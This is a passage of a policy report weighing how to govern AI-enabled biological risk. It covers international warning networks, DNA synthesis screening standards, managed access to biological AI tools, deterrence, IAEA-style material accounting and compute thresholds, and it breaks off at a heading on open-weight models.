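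The banking system also shows what can go wrong. American financial institutions file more than four million suspicious-activity reports a year, partly because banks can be penalized for missing a criminal but risk very little by sending a useless report. *After the Wan Chai assembly*, an editorial in The Standard (2026), also warns of "blanket de-risking", in which banks avoid whole classes of customers to protect themselves. DNA suppliers under similar pressure might turn away small laboratories or buyers in poorer countries, which would be hard to reconcile with the promise of peaceful exchange in Article X of the BWC.

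### The argument from pooled signals

The main argument for such a system is that several weak warnings can add up to a strong one. RAND, an American research institute, made this case in *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (August 2026), a report led by the biologist Steph Guerra. Two of the report's nine proposed measures concern detection: monitoring the use of AI models in real time, and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

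RAND's key takeaways, which Homeland Security Newswire reprinted, describe someone who deals with several AI models, DNA suppliers and equipment vendors. Each company sees something ambiguous, and only an analyst who sees all the dealings together can find a pattern. RAND concludes that this requires central infrastructure for sharing information, which no single company, agency or nation can build. The takeaways do not assign this job to Interpol or any other body, so they support central information sharing more than they support any particular body to run it.

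An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows how much pooling could achieve. Suppose the relevant services have one attacker for every 1,000,000 innocent users. Suppose also that there are five warning signals, each five times more likely to come from an attacker than from an innocent person, and that the signals are independent, so an innocent person who triggers one is no more likely to trigger another. Each signal a user triggers then multiplies the odds that they are an attacker by five.

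| Signals that an analyst sees together | Odds that the person is an attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| One | 1 to 200,000 |
| Two | 1 to 40,000 |
| Three | 1 to 8,000 |
| Four | 1 to 1,600 |
| Five | 1 to 320 |

A company that sees one signal has good reason to do nothing, since the odds are 200,000 to 1 that the customer is innocent. Each signal multiplies the odds that the customer is an attacker by 5, so an analyst who sees all five can multiply them by 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3,125. But among people who show all five signals, there are still about 320 innocent people for every attacker. Police can therefore use pooled signals to decide where to look, but not to justify an arrest. If a discreet check then found something 100 times likelier for an attacker than for an innocent person, there would be about three innocent people for every attacker.

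The calculation overstates the benefit of pooling signals, because real signals are rarely independent. A virologist who is developing a vaccine may ask a chatbot technical questions, order unusual DNA and buy specialised equipment, all for the same lawful reason. Once an analyst knows that the virologist works on a dangerous virus, the other signals add little. If five signals carried only as much information as two independent ones, the odds would be 1 to 40,000, and police would be overwhelmed by cases involving innocent scientists. Analysts would need to know who has a legitimate reason for such work, which is another argument for having biologists on the staff.

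The odds also do not measure how many attackers the system would miss. If attackers always produced each signal and innocent people did so one time in five, analysts would find every attacker. The ratio is still five to one if attackers produce each signal half the time and innocent people one time in ten, but only 1 attacker in 32 would then show all five signals. Analysts could also investigate people with three or four signals, but they would have to clear far more innocent people.

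### Suspect governments and untrustworthy members

Article 3 of Interpol's constitution bars it from political and military matters, so it cannot act against a government's weapons programme even if a member supplies good evidence. Terrorism is less clear-cut because terrorists usually have political aims. Interpol handles such cases by asking whether the ordinary criminal element of an act outweighs the political one, which allows it to help against people who plan mass murder. Its bioterrorism unit therefore concentrates on non-state actors and describes its mandate in terms of "ordinary law crimes".

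Supporters accept this limit and reply that a network for catching individuals should be judged on how well it catches them. RAND's report gives them some support because it treats states as a separate problem. Cutting off materials and information may stop a person with few resources, while deterring a state may require the threat of exposure or retaliation. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves the network without an answer to the most capable actors. The line between individuals and states is also less clear in practice. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. The police could pursue an ordinary murder case inside a military institution because the government wanted it solved. A government that wanted to hide what happened in such a laboratory could call the case a military secret and send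 Interpol nothing.

Members have also misused the notices. In November 2018 police in Thailand detained Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, on a red notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, because its policy protects refugees from notices requested by the country they fled, but he stayed in custody until February 2019. A government pursuing an exiled scientist would be tempted to accuse them of bioterrorism, and foreign police would find the accusation hard to assess.

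Interpol now reviews red notices before publishing them, and an independent commission can order the deletion of improper data. Members can also restrict which countries see the information they enter. These safeguards help, but withholding data from distrusted governments leaves gaps in the network. Many warnings don't need to name anyone, since a purple notice can simply describe a criminal method. Describing a biological method may itself be dangerous, however, so a notice sent to 196 countries would have to omit much of what made it useful.

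### Privacy and models that send no reports

Privacy law constrains companies more than police. European law, for example, allows personal data to leave the European Union only under set conditions, and a chatbot conversation can reveal a person's health, politics or unpublished research. The illustrative odds strengthen the privacy objection, since nearly everyone in the pool would be innocent. The best reply is for national units to compare reports within their own country and send abroad only the few cases that still look serious, with time limits for deleting the rest. That would protect more people's privacy, but it would miss a pattern spread across five countries, which is the kind an international network is meant to detect.

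Open-weight models remove one source of warnings, because anyone can run them on their own computer, where the developer cannot see misuse to report it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra says that developers cannot enforce safety controls once they have released a model, and that her team found several open-weight models comparable in capability to the leading closed ones.

As Guerra also stresses, an attacker would still need materials and laboratory work. Those later steps can produce warnings whichever model the attacker used. In the example above, losing one of the five signals would change the odds from 1 in 320 to 1 in 1,600, making the system weaker but not useless. However, the system would then depend more on DNA suppliers, and the new American policy's reporting rules don't cover the suppliers' privately funded customers.

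## The case for shared standards, national controls and defence without a new agency

A warning network has little to pass on unless DNA suppliers and AI companies check their customers. Any government can require those checks under its own law, without waiting for an international agency. People who doubt the value of a new body therefore tend to favour common technical standards that each country adopts and enforces itself. Some of them also expect someone to get past every control eventually. They would put more money into spotting outbreaks early, treating people quickly and tracing the attacker, so that an attack achieves little and whoever ordered it faces serious consequences.

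The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that the experts it consulted were unsure how fast the danger was growing but converged on layers of defence, including safeguards on AI models and checks on DNA orders.

### Standards that suppliers can adopt now

A DNA supplier receives an order as a string of letters representing genetic code. Screening software compares the string with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and staff look into any match. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether they have a lawful reason for the order. A common standard specifies which sequences count as dangerous, what proof a customer must give, and how well the software must perform on a test.

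Companies started screening voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to the mid-2000s, when private groups wrote the first software for suppliers. Leading suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to follow a shared protocol. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older essay in Issues in Science and Technology, defended this voluntary approach, arguing that regulations are slow to write and hard to change when the technology moves on. It also conceded that countries' measures were poorly coordinated.

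The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) tries to provide that coordination. It is an independent foundation that opened in Geneva in 2024 and grew out of work by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. It relies mainly on philanthropic grants and has no member states. Its best-known product is the Common Mechanism, a free screening tool. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists two other free tools, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano, and says cheap software has helped screening spread.

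IBBIS has no binding authority. It cannot demand to see a supplier's orders or fine a company that ignores its advice. Its influence comes from making screening so cheap that small suppliers have little excuse to avoid it, and from giving governments something ready-made to write into law. This work is useful, but a worldwide system that relies on a donor-funded foundation is vulnerable to losing its funding.

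Agreement on the technical content seems achievable. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC, 2025), an American research group, reported that NIST's test sequences worked well and that industry generally supported the pass and fail marks. It also wanted dangerous sequences to be defined by what they do, not only by lists of regulated organisms. Governments can adopt a test like NIST's without settling the questions that blocked the 2001 inspection protocol, such as who may enter whose laboratory.

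### From voluntary practice to law

The United States has gone further than most countries. Under its earlier rules, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal research money had to buy synthetic nucleic acids from suppliers that screen orders. A May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace that framework, and the replacement came out in November 2026, fifteen months late.

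The new policy has stronger enforcement. As NTI explains, NIST will write the standards, keep the list of dangerous sequences and test both the software and the suppliers, whereas the old framework largely trusted suppliers to describe their own compliance. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a customer's laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years. Because one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, universities have a strong reason to monitor their staff.

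No international inspectorate could impose a penalty like that without a vote among governments, which is probably the best argument for working through national law. But a single government can also undo its own rules. The American rules are executive policy, which a later president may revise, and NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress has yet to guarantee. 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work in so little time. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States and that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen.

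NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier, reseller and machine-maker, so that it also reaches privately funded buyers. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a June 2026 open letter (GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Major American suppliers have also endorsed legislation, mainly because firms that screen must compete with firms that save money by not screening.

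Other governments are further behind. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes screening duties for suppliers of synthetic DNA. The act would bind companies across the European Union directly if the European Parliament and the member governments approve it. British guidance from October 2024 asks suppliers and their customers to follow good practice but has no legal force. China also relies on voluntary guidance. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, which Tianjin University developed with Johns Hopkins and others, set out principles of responsible conduct for scientists but no screening test that a supplier could pass or fail. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists New Zealand among the places with an initiative parallel to the American one.

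The claim that standards work sooner than a treaty therefore needs qualifying. If the American rules take full effect in October 2027 as planned, they will have taken less than two and a half years from the executive order, whereas negotiators spent more than six years on an inspection protocol that never took effect. But these enforceable rules would still come about twenty years after the first voluntary software, and they would cover only part of one country's market.

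Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on DNA security, has set targets for 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90 percent applies to the suppliers that screen, then hitting both targets exactly would mean that 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of suppliers catch a dangerous order and 28 percent miss it. That would stop many careless attackers. It would do less against someone who knew which suppliers were weak, so the foundation also wants policies and disclosures that keep attackers guessing. (How reliably screening recognises sequences designed by AI is a separate problem.)

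### Managed access to biological AI tools

The same approach can apply earlier, while a user is still designing something on a computer. Under managed access, the developer of a biological AI tool decides who may use it and for what. Users might only have to register for a low-risk tool, but for one that could help someone design a dangerous agent, they might have to prove their employer and qualifications and describe their project.

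Under 3 percent of biological AI models have safeguards against misuse, according to NTI. Many come from universities, where researchers publish their work openly so that others can check and improve it. Companies have more practice at keeping control of their models. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude model had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, a step in drug development, but the company does not offer protein design and similar research capabilities for general use in its most capable model (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)). The developers of the leading general models have also committed to researching and sharing safeguards of this kind, according to their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

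RAND's Steph Guerra would extend managed access to biological data. She told Axios that she wants large new collections of this data to help cure diseases, with tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists can reach the parts most open to misuse. This could slow research. It could also shut out scientists whose universities are little known abroad, since a reviewer in California may find it hard to judge a laboratory in Nairobi. A developer can reduce both problems by deciding quickly and publishing its criteria, but someone still has to decide who counts as legitimate, and no international standard defines that. Managed access also cannot cover open-weight models.

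### The Munich exercise

In February 2025, senior officials and specialists compared managed access with other options in a tabletop exercise that NTI ran at the Munich Security Conference. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes how fourteen participants, from fields such as AI, biotechnology, security and public health, discussed a fictional pandemic as it unfolded in three stages. Ernest Moniz, the head of NTI, and the German diplomat Wolfgang Ischinger co-chaired the exercise.

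The scenario began in July 2026 with an unusual virus in an invented country, Ankovia. At that point 13 countries had reported 54,712 cases and 821 deaths, and scientists saw signs of genetic engineering. Four weeks later there were 363,333 cases, and investigators had traced the virus to an extremist group that included trained virologists and had used biological AI tools. By August 2027, when vaccine distribution began, the virus had infected more than 850 million people and killed more than 60 million. The participants then played members of an international commission of inquiry and judged how effective and feasible possible safeguards would be, and how much each would hold back useful science.

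Participants rated managed access as the most promising way to prevent misuse of biological design tools. They thought it moderately to highly effective, feasible, and unlikely to slow science if developers ran it well. They also supported incentives, such as making research grants conditional on biosecurity, which is roughly what the American policy on DNA orders now does. They were less sure about screening built into the tools, and one said current versions "aren't very good".

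NTI drew four recommendations from the discussion. Governments, industry and philanthropists should fund research into safeguards. Each national government should set up an AI safety and security institute that covers biology. International partners should develop and spread best practices through a global platform. Scientists and security agencies should use AI to prepare for pandemics.

Opponents of a new agency can point out that participants had a "limited appetite" for creating entirely new regimes and preferred to improve existing ones. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and NTI chose its members, who included two people from the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience and a former NTI president. Participants also said that the Biological Weapons Convention and the WHO lacked the technical expertise and flexibility to deal with AI-enabled threats, and the report calls for an official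 international forum to assess those threats. The exercise supports international coordination without inspectors, but someone would still have to host and fund the forum. NTI already runs an AIxBio Global Forum, but it is a private initiative and cannot make commitments on behalf of governments.

### Making attacks fail

If an attacker gets past every control, the damage depends on how soon doctors notice the outbreak and how quickly they can protect people. Hospitals that report unusual illness can provide early warning, as can laboratories that look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage. The same systems work for natural outbreaks, so a country benefits from them even if nobody attacks it.

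In the Munich scenario, cases rose from 54,712 to 363,333 in 28 days, doubling about every ten days. At that rate, if health authorities had recognised the outbreak a month sooner, they would have faced roughly an eighth as many cases. Real epidemics do not grow at a constant rate for long, but in the early weeks infections are still few enough for authorities to trace.

Vaccines alone would come too late to stop growth like that. The first COVID-19 vaccines received emergency approval about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to cut this to 100 days. At the pace of the fictional outbreak, cases would still double nearly ten times in 100 days, to more than 800 times the starting number, if nothing else slowed the spread. Until vaccines arrived, a country would need masks, tests, cleaner indoor air and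 hospital capacity. Gronvall argues for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness partly because both help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate.

After a workshop on the subject, the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, concluded that the tools for a robust defence are now largely available but that nobody has joined them into one system (CGSR 2026). The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* calls for American investment in AI for disease surveillance, medical treatments and forensics. These are forecasts of what investment could achieve, and during COVID-19 countries with good laboratories performed less well under pressure than the forecasts suggest.

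Attribution is harder because investigators have to establish whether an outbreak was natural, trace the agent to a laboratory, and then connect the laboratory to a person or government. Genetics helps most with the early steps, while the last usually depends on records, witnesses and intelligence. The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. The Biodefense Commission says methods have improved since then, but the United States is still not fully ready to determine responsibility for the next attack (Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*). The commission expects AI to help investigators but warns that AI might also be used to design agents that existing methods cannot trace.

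### Changing a government's incentives

A wealthy government can make, or buy elsewhere, almost anything a supplier refuses to sell it. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (ed. Paxton, 2024), an essay collection for NTI, therefore focuses on whether states want biological weapons at all. In one essay, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane propose discouraging states through more transparency about biological research, better attribution, and real accountability for violators. For terrorists with apocalyptic aims, they recommend focusing instead on restricting what those people can obtain.

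A simple formula shows how these measures fit together. Suppose that a government compares the benefit it expects from a successful attack (B) with the cost of the weapons programme (K) and the punishment it would suffer if others identified it (P). If *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds and *a* the chance of attribution, the expected gain is

*s*B − K − *a*P.

Vaccines and early warning lower *s*. Forensics raises *a*, and credible threats of sanctions or retaliation raise *P*. Because attribution and punishment are multiplied together, raising one has little effect if the other is near zero. If a powerful ally would shield the attacker, *P* is close to zero and even perfect forensics hardly changes the result. *P* may also be close to zero for an apocalyptic group, whose members do not fear sanctions and may not expect to survive.

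In another essay in the collection, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that any government that thinks the matter through should see highly contagious pathogens as bad weapons, because they would be impossible to control and could spread back to the country that released them. In the formula, B would then be negative. This argument is persuasive for pandemic agents, but it hardly applies to anthrax and other agents that do not spread easily from person to person, and it depends on leaders reasoning carefully.

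Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the sharpest criticism of relying on defence. Deterrence by denial tries to convince an enemy that an attack would fail, but most countries' defences are weak, and a policy that draws attention to them may reveal where to strike. She would instead stress how costly and unrewarding biological weapons are to develop. Her criticism applies much more to boasting about defences before they exist than to building them.

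Punishment also depends on accusing the right government. Paxton and Yassif cite a study by Seth Carus, who found that 44 countries had been suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Twenty-three had or probably had a programme at some point, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Punishing countries on suspicion alone would therefore have been wrong in nearly half of these cases.

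### RAND's nine measures, and acting alone

RAND's August 2026 strategy combines controls with defence. It aims restrictions mainly at people with few resources, and deterrence mainly at states and rich organisations. Three of its nine measures restrict dangerous information and AI tools. A fourth expands screening of products needed to make a weapon. Two monitor for signs of misuse, and the other three are meant to deter attacks by preparing for them.

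RAND also finds that several of the measures become less effective if the United States acts alone. Its summary does not list which ones, so the last column below is an inference from how each measure works.

| Measure | Whom it mainly affects | If one country acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models and managed access (three measures) | Individuals and groups with few resources | Weak once someone abroad publishes a comparable tool |
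| Wider screening of products and customers | Individuals and groups with few resources | Works at home; misses foreign sales |
| Real-time monitoring of AI use | Attackers who get round the restrictions | Covers only the companies it can regulate |
| Sharing of warning signs | Attackers who get round the restrictions | Misses patterns that cross borders |
| Early warning of outbreaks | States and well-funded groups | Sees outbreaks abroad late |
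| Attribution | States and well-funded groups | Possible, but other governments may not believe it |
| Rapid outbreak response | States and well-funded groups; limits harm from anyone | Protects people at home if supplies hold |

Supporters of an international body have good reason to cite RAND here. If even the United States cannot make these measures work alone, smaller countries can't either, and a plan based on national laws depends on many governments choosing to pass them. Even rapid response, which looks like the most self-sufficient measure in the table, may depend on foreign factories. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) includes supply chains in its account of how to withstand an attack, and the center elsewhere describes China's growing dominance in parts of drug manufacturing, including active ingredients.

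But the finding that countries need to coordinate does not show that they need an agency. They can coordinate on DNA screening by recognising one another's certificates or adopting the same industrial standard. None of the nine measures is a programme of laboratory inspections, so the finding gives little direct support to a biological IAEA. It supports the warning network more strongly, since RAND says that no single nation can build the infrastructure for sharing signals.

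The case for an international institution looks strongest on attribution. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological agents, and investigators who searched the country after the invasion found none. Governments remember this, and many would now doubt a US finding about another state's weapons even if it were correct. A neutral team would be easier to believe. The Secretary-General's Mechanism could supply one after an attack, so giving it a bigger budget and a permanent core staff might meet this need without a new treaty.

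### Moving to the least regulated country

The other main objection is that strict rules in one country push business to another. A supplier might relocate to avoid the cost of screening, or a customer who fails a check might order from abroad. Companies that follow the rules would then lose sales, and the danger would remain.

The risk for suppliers is smaller than it sounds, because the American policy applies to buyers who receive federal funding, wherever the supplier is based. A company that moved overseas would still need certification to sell to a federally funded laboratory in Boston. Hopkins expects such conditions on market access to spread screening worldwide through commercial pressure, without requiring diplomacy. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* puts the United States' share of the global synthetic biology market at about 40 percent, enough to make its standards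 hard for a large exporter to ignore. If the European Union passed compatible rules, a supplier that refused to screen would lose access to even more customers.

Commercial pressure does not affect a small company that sells only to private buyers in its own region, because such a company gains nothing from American certification. A person turned away elsewhere would look for this kind of supplier. Its government may also be unable to make it screen orders. NTI scores 178 countries below 50 out of 100 for their systems to prevent deliberate biological events, which suggests that many would struggle to enforce a screening law even if they passed one. Free software from IBBIS lowers the supplier's costs, but the government would still need trained officials to check that suppliers use it.

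A country with strict rules could restrict imports from uncertified suppliers, and a group of such countries could publish a list of places with serious failings, as the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. That would put pressure on governments that tolerate careless suppliers. It would also require a common assessment of each country, a secretariat to run it and a way for governments to dispute the result. The advocates of shared standards would then have built an international body, though it would examine national laws and leave laboratories to national inspectors.

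## Whether anything in biology or AI can be controlled as enriched uranium is

Inspectors, national or international, need something to count or watch. Nuclear inspectors have uranium and plutonium, and nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one or the other. An agency could guard an equivalent in biology or AI in much the same way, if one exists. Otherwise, inspectors would have to rely on other methods and would probably miss more.

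### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

Harris's *Concluding Observations*, the last chapter of a 2016 study for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, explains why governments have found nuclear technology easier to control than biology. A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium, which is made in an enrichment plant, or plutonium, which a reprocessing plant separates from used reactor fuel. When Harris wrote, only fifteen countries had such plants, and fewer than ten supplied the technology or nuclear reactors.

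A bomb also needs a substantial amount of material. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Its *Safeguards Glossary* sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. For uranium below 20 percent enrichment, the figure rises to 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a weapon-maker would have to enrich it further. These are planning values, not the minimum needed for a bomb. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

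*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) also sets out the agency's deadlines. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside used fuel, and one year for less enriched uranium. The deadlines can be longer in countries where the agency has found no sign of hidden nuclear work. They broadly follow the time a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. Cochran finds the one-month deadline puzzling, because the IAEA estimates that a state could shape plutonium metal into parts in seven to ten days, well before the deadline, and because diplomacy would need more than a month to stop it.

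To find a loss, inspectors work out a material balance for each plant:

*material unaccounted for* = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000 and ships 7,900. According to its records, 300 kilograms should remain. If staff measure only 292, 8 kilograms are unaccounted for, which is one significant quantity.

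Nobody can measure plutonium exactly while it moves through a plant as liquid and powder. The IAEA expects an error (one standard deviation) of about 1 percent at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For 8,000 kilograms of plutonium, that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors could not tell a gap of 8 kilograms from ordinary measurement error.

The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. Suppose they tolerate a false alarm in 5 percent of the years when nothing is missing. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the inspectors should set the alarm at 1.645 × 80 = 132 kilograms. To set off that alarm 95 percent of the time, a real loss would have to be another 132 kilograms larger, for a total of about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman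 2005) reports a similar estimate of 246 kilograms, by Marvin Miller of MIT, for Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. Taking stock every month would reduce the detectable loss to about 22 kilograms by the same method, but interrupting a large plant twelve times a year is expensive.

Gaps like these have occurred. Lyman describes a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, where 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994, after powder had built up inside the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment before announcing in late 1996 that the gap was below 10 kilograms. At Britain's Thorp plant, a leak of liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium went unnoticed for eight months. The staff who kept the plutonium accounts were the first to see a sign of it, in March 2005.

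Nuclear accounting is therefore less precise than people who want to copy it sometimes assume. But it still lets inspectors know which plants to watch and roughly how large their errors are, and they can make up for some of the error with seals and cameras.

### Why the balance does not close in biology

A harmless laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that students grow in classrooms, divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions. A cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so a litre of dense culture with a trillion cells contains roughly one gram of bacteria.

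If someone removes a thousandth of the cells from a culture that is doubling every 20 minutes, the rest will replace them in under two seconds, and weighing the culture afterwards would not show a loss. Given enough food, a single cell can become a trillion in 40 doublings, which take a little over 13 hours. Biology therefore has no equivalent of the IAEA's "significant quantity" of nuclear material, because an amount too small to weigh can become a large one overnight.

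The equation used to account for nuclear material has no term for growth. To apply it to living cultures, an inspector would have to add one, which would require knowing how fast each culture grew and for how long, how many cells died, and how many the staff destroyed as waste. The uncertainty in those figures would be far larger than the sample the inspector was looking for.

Laboratories can still count containers. The IAEA does this with nuclear material that stays in separate items, such as fuel assemblies, and expects none to be missing. A similar inventory of laboratory freezers is worth having because samples can be forgotten. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health. But an inventory can't show whether someone has grown a second culture from a vial that is still in its place.

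Smallpox virus is the nearest thing in biology to enriched uranium. It no longer circulates in nature, only two laboratories (one American and one Russian) may keep it, and the World Health Organization sends teams to inspect both. This arrangement depends on the virus having no other source, so it would not work for most dangerous organisms, which still occur in animals, soil or patients.

Biological equipment is also more common than nuclear equipment. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls, lists more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment, according to Harris. Much of that equipment also makes vaccines, medicines or food ingredients. Harris adds that producing and spreading an effective weapon remains much harder than most people believe. Practical skill is often what is scarce, and inspectors cannot seal it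 as they can a container of uranium.

Information is even harder to account for. The largest version of Evo 2, a biological AI tool whose developers released it openly in 2025, has 40 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

### Four questions for a chokepoint

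A control can work without a material balance if anyone making a weapon must use something that others can monitor. Four questions help to judge whether a material, tool or service meets that condition. Does a weapon-maker need it? Do only a few suppliers provide it? Can the supplier or an outsider see how customers use it? Could a weapon-maker switch to a substitute or get it elsewhere?

Synthetic DNA does well on the third question. A supplier has to read the whole sequence to make it, so it knows more about its product than the seller of almost any other laboratory material. Someone building a new design will usually need synthetic DNA, but someone working with an organism from nature may not. Dozens of companies supply synthetic DNA, far more than export enrichment technology, and American rules do not yet bind all of these suppliers. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled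 Biotechnology* recommends a central system to compare orders across suppliers.

The effectiveness of screening also depends on its accuracy. The software is most reliable when an order closely matches a known dangerous sequence. It is less reliable with unfamiliar ones, because biologists cannot always predict what a sequence will do from its letters alone. Researchers have shown that screening can miss some harmful sequences designed with AI. Software updates have made it miss fewer of them, but it still misses some.

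A supplier could set its software to flag more orders so that it misses fewer dangerous ones, but like the plutonium inspectors it would then have more false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 1 percent of 100,000 lawful orders a year, staff have 1,000 to review. At 5 percent they have 5,000. The inspectors can at least estimate their error by measuring the same material repeatedly. A screening test covers only the sequences chosen for it, so a supplier can pass without knowing how often its software would miss a design that nobody has seen before.

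Benchtop synthesisers are easier to track than DNA because they have serial numbers and few companies make them. The Belfer Center proposes a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers, approval before purchase, a register of owners and a record of each transfer. Governments treat nuclear equipment in a similar way, and the scheme could work reasonably well for new machines, but the register would also have to include those already in use. Most laboratories do not need a synthesiser because they can order DNA by post. Controlling the machines would therefore mainly stop people from using them to avoid the controls on DNA suppliers.

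Contract laboratories run experiments for paying clients. At the more automated ones, a client sends instructions over the internet and robots do the work. These laboratories could supply the practical skill that an AI user lacks. Their operators see each request and could check customers as DNA suppliers do. There are still few highly automated laboratories, so this is a good time to agree on a standard. But ordinary contract laboratories are numerous and often see only part of a client's project, and a government or group with its own trained staff does not need contract laboratories.

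Biological data matters mainly at an earlier stage, when developers train AI tools. The Belfer Center describes three large public databases, in the United States, Europe and Japan, that archive genetic data on viruses and much else. Researchers everywhere have copies, and no agency could retrieve them. Evo 2's developers chose to exclude viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data, but the sequences remained public.

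Future AI tools will probably need experimental results that nobody has produced yet, and whoever funds those experiments can decide who sees the most hazardous results. Tiered access of the kind Steph Guerra of RAND proposes would therefore be most effective if funders set it up before the data exists. It would do little about tools that are already trained.

### Computing power

Computing power looks like the part of AI most similar to uranium. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons: large training runs need big installations that draw a lot of electricity, governments can restrict sales of advanced chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations. The supply chain is also narrow. As of 2023, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated production of the most advanced chips, and Samsung and Intel were the only other producers.

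These advantages apply much more to the largest general models than to biological AI tools, which have used far less computation in training. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion units of genetic sequence. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each unit of data, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The developers of ESM3, the protein model, reported just over 10^24. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4, a general model that xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26, more than 200 times as many as Evo 2.

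The table converts these figures into numbers of chips, assuming that a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and that the developer wants to finish in 30 days.

| Training run or legal threshold | Operations | Chips needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 480,000 |
| Belfield's proposed threshold | 10^26 | 96,000 |
| EU threshold for "systemic risk" | 10^25 | 9,600 |
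| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2,100 |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,000 |
| AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure tool (estimate) | 3 × 10^21 | 3 |

A data centre with several hundred thousand chips is hard to hide, but a few chips fit under a desk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. The largest biological tools fall at or below the bottom of that range, and most fall far below it.

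Governments could set a lower threshold for biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one at 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A legal duty at that level is reasonable because universities and companies would mostly obey it. Checking on those that did not would be much harder, since about 100 chips could do the training in a month and many universities have that many.

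Even for the largest models, the tools for checking are immature. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report, with no independent way to verify them. Meters built into chips could make independent checks possible, but they would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Meanwhile, better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. China is also building its own chip industry, which may weaken the control that other countries now have over chip supply.

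### Closed models and open weights

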